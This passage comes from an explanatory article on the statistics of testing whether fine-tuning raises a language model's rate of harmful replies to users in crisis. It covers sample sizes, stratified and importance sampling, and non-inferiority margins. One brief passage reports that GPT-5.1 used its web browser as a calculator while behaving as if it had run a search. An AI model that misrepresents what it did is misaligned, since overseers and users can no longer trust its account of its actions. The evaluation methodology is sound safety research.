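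The arithmetic is still useful. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true harm rate between seeds, p for the recipe's average harm rate, S for the number of seeds and n for the number of independent replies from each model. Then

variance of the recipe's measured rate = [τ² + p(1 − p)/n] / S

Collecting more replies shrinks only the second term. Suppose a recipe produces models with an average harm rate of 0.6% and a τ of 0.15 percentage points. This τ is invented because there seems to be no published estimate for crisis replies. With 7,800 replies from one model, the standard error for the recipe is 0.17 points. Dividing the same number of replies among models trained with five different seeds reduces it to 0.11 points.

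With a single seed, a larger test can make false conclusions about the recipe more likely. Suppose the recipe leaves the average harm rate unchanged at 0.3%, again with a τ of 0.15 points. A test with 7,800 replies per model will find a significant change in about 32% of runs, and one with 78,000 in about 72%. Most of these changes are real differences between that run's model and the original, but another run of the same recipe might well differ in the other direction.

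A developer deciding whether to release one particular model doesn't need other seeds, because users will only use that model. The developer needs several seeds to make a claim about a method ("warmth training causes harm") or if they will retrain regularly. Even five seeds give only a rough idea of the variation. If the rates are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

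Ibrahim and colleagues trained one warm version of each of five models. All five changed in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, because five independent runs would agree by chance only one time in 16. The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the study's preprint, accuracy on the unmodified questions fell by 15.1 points for Mistral-Small but by only 0.25 for Llama-8B. With one run per model, the experiment can't show whether this gap reflects a difference between the models or random variation between seeds.

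### Could the refusal test after warmth training have found a rare change?

Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench to compare how often the original and warm models refused harmful requests, and they report the rates with 95% intervals in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

| Model | Original refused | Warm version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 99.0% (98.1 to 99.8) | 98.7% (97.5 to 99.4) |
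| Llama-70B | 95.4% (93.6 to 97.1) | 93.5% (91.3 to 95.6) |
| Llama-8B | 97.9% (96.7 to 99.0) | 98.3% (97.1 to 99.2) |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5% (47.3 to 56.2) | 52.1% (47.7 to 56.4) |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% (97.7 to 99.6) | 98.5% (97.3 to 99.4) |

Every percentage matches a whole number of refusals out of 520, the size of AdvBench, so each model probably answered each request once. If so, Llama-70B complied with 24 requests before training and 34 after it. Newcombe's interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 4.8, so the compliance rate could have doubled without the test detecting it.

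Qwen-32B initially complied with five requests, or 1%, and its compliance rate would have had to rise to about 3.5% for the test to have 80% power. A test of this size would almost always miss the doubling in the running example. The judge adds uncertainty because it agreed with each of two human raters on only 91.9% of a sample of 235 replies. That sample was not an ordinary mix, but a disagreement rate of about 8% is large compared with a compliance rate of 1%.

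The test was adequate for its original purpose of checking whether weakened guardrails explained the drop in accuracy. The published paper concludes that this is unlikely, and a change of a point or two in refusals could hardly account for an average rise of seven points in factual errors. But the results can't show that warmth training leaves rare harmful behaviour unchanged.

### Regressions in system cards

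Developers report regressions in sensitive conversations, but usually with too little detail for readers to judge them. In their model cards, they compare successive models, which can differ by much more than one round of fine-tuning, and many of the failures they count are milder than active harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a "slight regression" on mental health for GPT-5.1 Instant compared with the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The category covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and OpenAI tested it with deliberately difficult conversations. But early measurements on live users showed a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. On self-harm and suicide, the live results were neutral for Instant and slightly better for Thinking, also with low confidence.

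OpenAI warns that undesired replies are extremely rare and its live tests were relatively small, so these measurements have wide error bars. Because the card gives no sample sizes, readers can't tell whether replies became worse in difficult conversations and better in ordinary ones, or whether either result was chance. The neutral result for self-harm and suicide is especially hard to interpret. If the live test had included 2,000 crisis replies from each model, it would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of undesired replies from 0.3% to 0.6%.

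Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives scores with margins. In one test, another Claude model plays a user in conversations of several turns about suicide and self-harm. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. A second test uses single messages and measures the share of harmless replies, but the table shows the share not graded harmless. The table's last three rows come from Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. All the scores are for the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds.

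| Model | Appropriate over several turns | Not harmless, single message |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 70% ± 13 | 0.40% ± 0.26 |
| Mythos 5 | 54% ± 14 | 0.33% ± 0.22 |
| Fable 5 | 58% ± 14 | 0.66% ± 0.30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% ± 10 | 0.79% ± 0.23 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% ± 9 | 0.35% ± 0.19 |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% ± 14 | 0.70% ± 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 69% ± 9 | 0.72% ± 0.20 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% ± 10 | 1.20% ± 0.30 |

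Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 regressed from Mythos Preview on the longer conversations. Anthropic's section gives no sample sizes and does not define its margins of error, but readers can partly infer both. If the margins are 95% intervals, each of the three models had about 50 conversations. If they were single standard errors, each model would have had only about a dozen, too few to produce some of the published percentages.

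If the margins are 95% intervals, the fall from 70% to 54% is 16 points, plus or minus 19. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5's fall to 58% is even weaker evidence. With 50 conversations per model, the test would have 80% power only if the score dropped from 70% to about 43% or lower.

This calculation treats the two sets of conversations as independent, although the models probably faced the same scenarios. If Mythos 5 failed in eight scenarios where Mythos Preview succeeded, and the reverse never happened, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.008. If Mythos 5 alone failed in 16 scenarios and Mythos Preview alone failed in eight, it would be 0.15. Both patterns produce the same scores of 70% and 54%. Publishing how many scenarios each model alone failed would let readers calculate the actual p-value.

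Anthropic's policy experts also found evidence of the regression when they read the conversations. Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice the card describes as clinically contested, and more often introduced a diagnosis the user had not mentioned, but it was less inclined to agree with statements of hopelessness. Specific, repeated faults are better evidence of a change than a 16-point gap in 50 conversations, and they show the developer what to fix. With the system prompt for Anthropic's own chat product, Fable 5 scored 96% ± 6, an improvement far too large to be chance.

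In the single-message results, the share of replies not graded harmless was 0.33% for Mythos 5 and 0.66% for Fable 5, an apparent doubling almost identical to the running example. The two share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. The gap between their rates is 0.33 percentage points, give or take 0.37 (p ≈ 0.08). This is slightly stronger statistical evidence than the drop from 70% to 54%, but chance is a more plausible explanation than extra safeguards doubling the harm. The margins of error imply roughly 2,500 replies per model, which would give about 35% power to detect a real doubling from 0.3% to 0.6%.

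A test of this size can detect a larger change. Between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, the share of replies not graded harmless rose from 0.35% to 1.20%, a difference of 0.85 ± 0.36 points. These scores come from different cards, so the comparison holds only if the test stayed the same. Anthropic notes that routine updates to its tests alter earlier models' scores. For example, Fable 5's score on the longer conversations with the product's system prompt was 96% in the June card and 100% in the later one. The 100% is given without a margin of error, but if it also comes from about 50 conversations, then by the rule of three the failure rate could be as high as 6%.

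The later card compares Fable 5.1's 60% on the longer conversations with Mythos 5's 54% and calls overall performance in this area comparable. Mythos Preview's 70% is no longer in the table. Comparing each release only with the one before it can let harm build up unnoticed. Suppose the harm rate rises by a third with each of three releases, from 0.3% to 0.4%, 0.53% and 0.71%. If every comparison uses 7,800 fresh replies per model, there is a 45% chance that none of the three comparisons shows a significant rise. Comparing the third release directly with the original model would detect the increase 95% of the time.

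## Harder prompts and other ways to measure rare harm with fewer replies

A tester who can't collect 7,800 replies per model can use prompts that models often answer badly. If the original model's harm rate on such prompts is 10%, detecting a doubling to 20% takes about 200 replies per model, according to the power formula.

However, the result applies only to the hard prompts. Most people in distress send messages that are easier to answer well, so the rate of harmful replies could double on hard prompts without doubling, or even increasing, on typical messages.

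### Hard tests and ordinary traffic

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it reported results from offline tests and estimated how the rate of undesired replies changed in real use. The offline tests used more than 1,000 conversations per subject, chosen because they were likely to draw undesired replies. The table counts every reply that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, a much wider category than active harm.

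| Subject | Offline failures before | Offline failures after | Relative fall offline | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

With 1,000 conversations per model, the 14-point offline fall for self-harm has a margin of error of about 3 points. The offline and production percentages for self-harm are close, but this may be luck, because the offline tests showed a much larger improvement than production in the other two subjects. OpenAI also added safeguards during the same period, so the new model may not account for the whole fall in production.

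*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, compared the two approaches over several releases. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model up to a user's latest message and had the new model write the next reply. They then tested whether these resampled replies or OpenAI's hard prompts better predicted what happened after release. In 13 cases, the production rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Resampling predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the test could not show a change.

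Self-harm was not among the 13 cases because its production rate barely moved.

| Model | Unsafe self-harm replies to hard prompts | Unsafe self-harm replies in production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of unsafe replies fell by almost three quarters on hard prompts but by only about a quarter in production. The production fall could easily be chance, since it is based on roughly 10 unsafe replies in 200,000 for GPT-5.2 and 26 in 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

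The production figures are shares of all replies, including those about recipes and homework. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, detecting a doubling would take about 470,000 replies from each model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would also produce 5 flags per 100,000 even if no reply were harmful. A developer can use far fewer replies by first filtering the traffic for crisis prompts and resampling only those, though the result then depends on how well the filter recognises them.

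Outsiders have no access to production traffic. Williams and colleagues tried resampling WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a release decision on.

### Prompts chosen because the original model failed

Developers often build hard test sets from their own models' failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes test sets built around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal replies. If the tester selects prompts this way, the original model will usually look better on a retest, even though it hasn't changed.

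Suppose the original model's harm rate over a large pool of prompts is 0.3%, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.1. The tester sends each prompt once and keeps those that drew a harmful reply. The original model's rate on the kept prompts is 100% because they were selected that way. If the original model answers them again, the rate drops to 10.3%, because many of those prompts were only slightly risky and drew a harmful reply by chance. A tester who compared the old replies with new ones from the fine-tuned model would therefore see a large improvement even if fine-tuning had no effect.

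Collecting fresh replies from both models removes this error but leaves another. The kept prompts are the ones the original model handles worst, and the fine-tuned model may do worst on different prompts. Suppose fine-tuning doubled the harm rate over the whole pool to 0.6%, again with a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, and the two models' harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. On the kept prompts, the fine-tuned model's expected rate is 7.6%, against 10.3% for the original. The tester would see a fall of about a quarter when the rate had actually doubled, and collecting more replies to these prompts would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

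Two safer options are to have clinicians choose prompts by their content, or to screen the same pool with both models and keep every prompt on which either failed. The second option treats the models alike as long as the comparison uses newly generated replies.

A set built from past failures also contains no examples of new ones. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated review of resampled traffic would have caught this before release. Fine-tuning for warmth could likewise create a kind of harmful reply that no earlier model gave.

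### Combining ordinary and high-risk prompts

*Stratified sampling* uses hard prompts without giving up the estimate for ordinary users. The tester divides the population of crisis prompts into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by how common each stratum is in real use. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the population and gave an observed harm rate pₕ in nₕ replies, then

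estimated harm rate = Σ Wₕ × pₕ

variance = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

Suppose 2% of crisis prompts are high-risk, with a harm rate of 10%, and the other 98% are ordinary, with a rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. With 7,800 replies and no strata, the standard error is 0.062 percentage points. The table compares different ways of dividing the same number of replies between the two groups.

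| Replies to ordinary prompts | Replies to high-risk prompts | Standard error | Share of variance from ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,644 | 156 | 0.060 points | 35% |
| 6,534 | 1,266 | 0.042 points | 84% |
| 3,900 | 3,900 | 0.051 points | 96% |
| 780 | 7,020 | 0.111 points | 99.6% |

In the last row, the tester collects about 700 harmful replies but still gets a worse estimate than without strata. One harmful reply to an ordinary prompt raises the estimate by 0.126 points, as much as about 440 harmful replies to high-risk prompts. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts, which are heavily weighted but hardly sampled.

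The second row uses *Neyman allocation*, the best possible division of replies among strata. The number of replies in each stratum is proportional to Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), the stratum's share of the population times the standard deviation of one reply. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this rule by minimising the variance for a fixed total number of replies. The same derivation gives the proportional allocation in the first row when the aim is a guarantee that holds however much each stratum varies.

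If fine-tuning doubles the rate in both strata, Neyman allocation reduces the number of replies needed from 7,800 to about 3,600 per model. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found a similar gain in simulations with toxic online comments, where stratifying saved up to half of the labelling or none of it, depending on the choice of strata. The 3,600 is approximate because the tester should expect only about three harmful replies to ordinary prompts from the original model and six from the fine-tuned one, too few for the bell-curve formula to be reliable.

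Neyman allocation requires the harm rates that the tester is trying to measure. A pilot study can supply rough values, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated allocation less efficient than an equal split. This problem is worse when harm is rare. If ordinary prompts have a harm rate of 0.1%, a pilot of 500 has a 61% chance of finding no harmful replies, and the formula would then assign no further replies to the stratum that matters most. A cautious tester would assume a small positive rate there.

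The shares Wₕ also have to be right. If high-risk prompts were 4% of the population instead of 2%, the overall harm rate would be 0.5% instead of 0.3%. An error in the shares can also reverse a comparison. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the rate on high-risk prompts from 10% to 6% but doubles it on ordinary ones from 0.1% to 0.2%. With a 2% share, the overall rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, and with a 4% share it falls by 0.06. The tester should therefore report each stratum's result beside the weighted total.

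Pinterest uses a finer version of this method. Dobi and colleagues draw posts with a probability that depends on their number of views and on a risk score from an existing model, then weight each drawn post by its views divided by that probability. The risk score only affects which posts get reviewed, so a poor score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. A small constant in the formula ensures that posts with low scores can still be drawn. A developer could sample logged crisis prompts in the same way.

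Dobi and colleagues monitor the weights with a version of the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of ten items has a weight of 100 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the ten items provide little more information than one. When an estimate jumps, Pinterest has experts review the violations that influenced it most before accepting the change as real. The same check would be useful for crisis replies, because one misjudged reply to an ordinary prompt could create an apparent regression.

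### Severity scores instead of a yes-or-no count

A graded score can distinguish a cold, unhelpful reply from a perfect one, while a yes-or-no count of harmful replies treats them as the same. Suppose a judge gives 0 to a good reply, 1 to a minor fault, 2 to a serious fault and 3 to active harm, and that 8% of the original model's replies get a 1, 2% get a 2 and 0.3% get a 3. The average score is then 0.129. The table shows how many replies per model would be needed to detect three possible effects of fine-tuning, using either the average score or the count of harmful replies.

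| Effect of fine-tuning | New average score | Replies needed with the average | Replies needed with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of fault double | 0.258 | 225 | 7,800 |
| Only active harm doubles | 0.138 | 35,400 | 7,800 |
| Active harm doubles, minor faults fall to 6% | 0.118 | Average moves the wrong way | 7,800 |

Average scores are therefore very good at detecting a rise in active harm if milder faults rise with it, and bad at it otherwise. In the first case, almost all the evidence comes from minor and serious faults. The tester can be confident that replies got worse, but 225 replies will probably contain at most one or two cases of active harm from either model, so the doubling of active harm is an assumption. In the third case, the average reply has improved, but more replies are actively harmful. Training for warmth could plausibly do this by removing cold replies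 while adding a few that validate hopelessness.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues graded gpt-4o-mini's replies about suicidal thoughts and found far more middling replies than harmful ones. A change in the model's average grade would therefore mostly reflect replies that lacked help rather than harmful ones.

The tester also has to choose a number for each grade. Scoring active harm as 100 instead of 3 would make the average behave almost exactly like the yes-or-no count, so the test would need the same 7,800 replies. Tests that use only the order of the grades avoid this choice, but common mild faults still dominate their results. A graded score is a good early warning, but the tester should report the count of harmful replies separately.

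Many judges give graded scores, which testers convert to a yes-or-no result using a threshold. Angell and colleagues, for example, counted replies to harmful requests as harmful if their judge scored them at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold would produce more positives and more power, but the power would be to detect a milder kind of failure.

### Importance sampling

All the methods so far require the tester to see harmful replies from the model being tested. *Importance sampling* instead takes replies from an altered version that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability that the tested model would write reply x, Q(x) is the probability under the altered model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

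(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P/Q is the reply's weight. Suppose the tested model answers a prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time and the altered model does so 20% of the time. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 200 are harmful. If each of these has a weight of 0.005, their weights add up to 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the tested model's rate of 0.1%. Sampling 1,000 replies directly from the tested model would find, on average, one harmful reply. If the harmful replies' weights were all equal, as in this example, the altered model's 1,000 replies would give an estimate as precise as about 250,000 direct ones.

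Real weights vary a lot, so the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues report matching direct counts from 10,000 replies per prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked this on 313 harmful requests, 20 leading questions testing for flattery, and 20 testing for made-up facts. The comparison left out prompts whose direct count was zero, so it did not verify the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. They did not test crisis prompts or compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

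The method requires the probability that each model assigns to every token, so it can't be used on most hosted products. It also assumes that the altered model can produce every harmful reply the tested model can, and in practice the altered model has to produce them fairly often. If the tested model's harmful replies are mostly gentle agreement with hopelessness and the altered model's are mostly blunt, a sample from the altered model may contain no gentle ones. The estimate will then usually be much too low, and evaluators won't be able to detect the error from the data.

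Importance sampling also does not change the differences between prompts, so the number of prompts still limits how precisely a tester can estimate the harm rate on similar prompts.

### Mixing a model with a less safe variant

*Logit-path extrapolation*, published in May 2026, uses a second version of the model with less safety training. The tester mixes the two models' token scores in several proportions, measures the failure rate in the mixtures where failures are common, and extends the trend to the original model (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). If the rate falls from 32% to 8% to 2% in equal steps, each step divides it by four, so two more steps would give 0.5% and 0.125%.

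The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way to the original model, a pattern that has been observed but is not guaranteed. The developers tested the method on harmful requests to a model with 4 billion parameters and reported needing up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling. That figure is for sorting requests by whether the model would fulfil them at least once in 100,000 tries, which is easier than measuring a rate and far easier than telling 0.3% from 0.6%. The test did not involve crisis replies or the effect of fine-tuning.

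Reichherzer and colleagues come closest to the comparison a tester needs, with a method that estimates a model's failure rates before and after fine-tuning from one batch of about 1,000 judged replies. The method calculates the slope of the line from the token probabilities of the failures in that batch, so it doesn't need to measure the rate at several points. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a large direct count. That is impressive for rates as low as a few in 100,000, but a threefold error could hide a real doubling of the failure rate or show a doubling that didn't happen.

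All 41 cases involved one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code with security flaws. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batches, and it worked well when the flaw had a single form. In one case where the altered model's failures included none of the programs that the tested model got wrong, the estimate was about 77 times too low, and its 95% interval was far from the true rate. This problem is likely to be worse for harmful replies to someone in crisis, which can take many more forms than a coding error.

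They also designed the method for cases where training suppresses a failure, and it gives no extrapolated estimate if the slope has the opposite sign. To measure a regression, a tester would have to swap the two models' roles, which means guessing the direction of the change in advance.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an altered one, and repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished replies that seem likely to end in harm. They report that this is more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. The method depends on signals inside the model that identify those replies early, and a reply that turns harmful only in its last sentence may show few such signals beforehand.

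### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic instead predict how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful reply when users send far more prompts than the test contained. They estimate each test prompt's harm probability p and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger number of prompts.

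Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability, p, of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Moving from the first threshold to the second multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If each further tenfold step does the same, one prompt in 10,000 will have a harm probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

The forecast assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the ten riskiest already follow the line. With so few points, a different sample of test prompts can change the result a lot. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of tests on requests for dangerous information. They also tested multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but not crisis replies or changes after fine-tuning. Forecasts with this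 accuracy are useful for deciding whether a severe failure is likely to appear, but they are much too coarse to detect a doubling.

The closest test to crisis replies comes from Transluce. According to its description in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained agents to search for realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour and to calculate a lower bound on how often it occurs. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. This method is valuable for finding failures, but lower bounds can't show that fine-tuning made a model worse, because a higher bound for the fine-tuned model may only mean that the search went better.

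For now, these methods are more useful for finding high-risk prompts than for measuring a change in the harm rate. A tester can run the search on both models, so that it doesn't favour either, and use the results to decide which prompts belong in the high-risk stratum. The tester can then count harmful replies directly.

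## Showing that fine-tuning did no harm, with a full worked design

Finding no significant rise in harmful replies doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is as safe as the original, though developers often conclude that it does. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real rise. A test with 500 replies per model misses the doubling in the running example about 98% of the time, while one with 7,800 misses it about 20% of the time. A rule of releasing any model without a significant rise therefore favours developers who run smaller tests.

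### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. They use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they assume that the new drug is worse by at least a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, and check whether the data rule this out. The name is slightly misleading because, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) points out, the test can show only that the new drug is not worse by more than the margin.

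For crisis replies, the tester fixes the largest acceptable rise in the harm rate, Δ, before collecting data. The fine-tuned model passes if the upper limit of the interval for the rise is below it:

observed rise + 1.645 × SE < Δ

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of passing a model whose harm rate really rose by Δ. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the observed rises scatter around zero, and 80% of tests pass when Δ is 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for the number of replies per model gives

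n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

With a harm rate p of 0.3% in both models and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, the required sample size is 6.18 × 0.005982 / 0.000009, or about 4,100 independent replies per model. Each model should produce about 12 harmful replies. If the original produces 12, the fine-tuned model passes with 15 (the upper limit on the difference is 0.28 points) and fails with 16 (0.31 points).

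A small test now makes it harder for the developer to pass. If neither model gives a harmful reply in 500 replies, the upper limit on the increase in the harmful-reply rate is 0.54 percentage points by Newcombe's method, so the fine-tuned model fails.

In a very large test, a model can pass despite a statistically significant rise in harmful replies. If the rate rose from 0.3% to 0.4% and each model gave 78,000 replies, a typical 95% interval for the rise would run from 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points, which is above zero but well below the margin of 0.3 points. The European Medicines Agency's guideline accepts such a result as non-inferior and says that if the result seems unacceptable, the margin was wrongly chosen.

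Careless work tends to hide differences between models, which is dangerous in a non-inferiority test because it makes the study more likely to succeed, whereas it would make an ordinary comparison more likely to fail. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns about this in its guidance. Suppose the judge catches only 60% of harmful replies from either model. A true rise from 0.3% to 0.6% then looks like a rise from 0.18% to 0.36%, and with 4,100 replies per model the chance of wrongly passing the fine-tuned model goes from 5% to about 27%. Prompts that are too easy also make a wrong pass more likely.

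Drug trials can guard against this by giving a third group of patients a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish the established drug from the placebo, its finding that the two drugs are alike means little. A tester can do something similar by including a model known to be worse.

### Where the margin comes from

In the FDA's guidance, a margin has two parts. The first is the whole benefit of the existing drug, estimated from earlier trials, because a new drug that lost all of it would be no better than a placebo. The second is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept. This is a clinical judgment, and it is usually smaller than the first. For example, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after heart attacks by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that a replacement had to keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial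 of reteplase, a newer drug, had to rule out a rise in deaths of 1.05 points (half of 2.1). It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The European guideline objects to setting a margin purely as a share of the existing benefit, because a large benefit doesn't make a large loss unimportant. The objection applies to language models too. If earlier safety training had cut a model's harm rate from 3% to 0.3%, a margin that preserved half of that improvement would allow the rate to rise to 1.65%, more than five times its current level.

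The guideline also rules out justifying a margin by a standardised effect size, such as Cohen's h, or by the size of the study, since the harm that patients can tolerate does not depend on the researchers' budget. Researchers do not always comply. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the protocol for a trial of reducing unnecessary tests in Swedish intensive care units, sets a margin of 3 percentage points for deaths. It argues that a real effect of that size is implausible, but also that a margin of 1 or 2 points would require a trial several times larger.

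Testers of language models will be tempted in the same way, because halving the margin quadruples the number of replies the test requires. The table applies each margin to the hypothetical service with 150,000 replies to crisis prompts a week.

| Margin | Replies per model | Extra harmful replies a week if the whole margin were used up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.3 points | 4,100 | 450 |
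| 0.15 points | 16,400 | 225 |
| 0.1 points | 37,000 | 150 |

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is due to replace the 2005 text, covers safety outcomes directly. It defines the margin for them as an acceptable increase in risk, to be justified on clinical grounds. Under the draft, an acceptable difference should also be smaller than one a trial would set out to detect. By that standard, a margin of 0.3 points is too large for the running example, because it equals the doubling the tester is worried about. A developer who regards a doubling as serious should probably choose 0.15 points or less.

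A margin can also be a ratio, such as "the harm rate must not double". A ratio protects users better if the original model turns out to be safer than expected. If the original rate were 0.1%, for example, a fixed margin of 0.3 points would allow it to quadruple. But in the running example a ratio requires about 8,600 replies per model, twice as many as the fixed margin, because the tester must also show that the original model's true rate isn't much lower than the measured rate.

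One way to choose a margin is to ask the people who will rely on the result. Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, gave each of 106 clinicians and pharmacists a summary of an invented trial comparing 7 and 14 days of antibiotics for critically ill children. In every version, more children died with the shorter treatment, but the difference was within the margin. The shorter treatment was acceptable to 73% of those shown a margin of 5 percentage points, 79% of those shown 10 and 44% of those shown 20.

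Almost half would accept a margin of 20 points for children's deaths, which suggests that many readers pay more attention to the label "non-inferior" than to the size of the margin. A developer who copied the method should express the margin as extra harmful replies a week and ask people who have been suicidal as well as clinicians.

### Whether any margin is acceptable when people may die

Some critics reject margins altogether. *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests* (Garattini and Bertele', 2007) started the dispute in the *Lancet*. In a later letter, Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) compared non-inferiority trials to giving patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. They argued that patients give up part of a benefit for lesser advantages, such as convenience, which researchers claim but often do not prove. The Italian National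 Bioethics Committee advised ethics committees to approve only trials designed to show that a treatment is better. Garattini coordinated the group that prepared this advice, so it was not an independent verdict.

The European Medicines Agency concedes in its 2005 guideline that discussing an acceptable number of extra deaths is ethically very difficult. But it argues that no finite study can rule out every degree of inferiority, so researchers accept some margin even if they refuse to name one. For extreme cases, the agency allows researchers to test instead whether the new drug is better, using a less strict significance level, but it admits that the chosen level still implies a margin.

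Tests of language models usually leave the margin unstated, so the sample size determines it. If a developer promises to accept no increase in harm, then releases a model because 500 replies showed no significant rise, the developer has in practice accepted any rise that such a test would normally miss. With an original rate of 0.3%, that includes a rise of one percentage point to 1.3%, more than four times the original rate.

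A developer who wants a margin of zero can require proof that the fine-tuned model is safer than the original. A model with an unchanged harm rate would then pass only 5% of the time, however many replies the tester collected. Even if fine-tuning had halved the rate to 0.15%, the tester would need about 12,300 replies from each model for an 80% chance of a pass. This policy suits training meant to improve crisis replies, but it would block almost all other fine-tuning.

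In *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a margin can be justified because patients may reasonably accept a small risk for a large benefit. Some of them work on such a trial, testing whether certain heart patients can safely do without an implanted defibrillator. Because the implant can cause severe complications, the trial would tolerate a yearly death rate of about 5.26% without it, compared with 4.75% with it. They accept a margin only if the other benefits are proven and large enough, and if patients find it acceptable. Their review of published protocols found only one that justified its margin on clinical grounds.

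This defence is weaker for a chatbot. The heart patients who take the extra risk are the same ones who avoid the complications, and they consent to the risk. When a developer fine-tunes a model to sound friendlier, the extra risk falls on users in crisis, who have not consented to it, while most of the people who enjoy the friendlier tone are not in crisis. The critics' demand for proven benefits is therefore reasonable here too, and a developer should at least have evidence that the warmer model helps its users before using up any of a safety margin.

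### Setting error rates by the cost of mistakes

A conventional significance test limits false alarms more strictly than missed harm, which is the wrong priority for a release decision. With 7,800 replies per model, it keeps false alarms to 2.5% but misses 20% of doublings in the rate of harmful replies. The non-inferiority test with 4,100 replies misses 5% of doublings and holds back 20% of unchanged models. That higher rate of delay is the main reason it needs fewer replies.

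Which balance is right depends on what each mistake costs. Kaur derives a rule from the loss ratio L, the cost of releasing a worse model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing is the better choice when

P(worse | data) × cost of a bad release ≤ P(not worse | data) × cost of a delay

Dividing both sides shows that the odds that the model is worse must be no more than 1/L. These odds are the odds before the test, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so the likelihood ratio must be no more than

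τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

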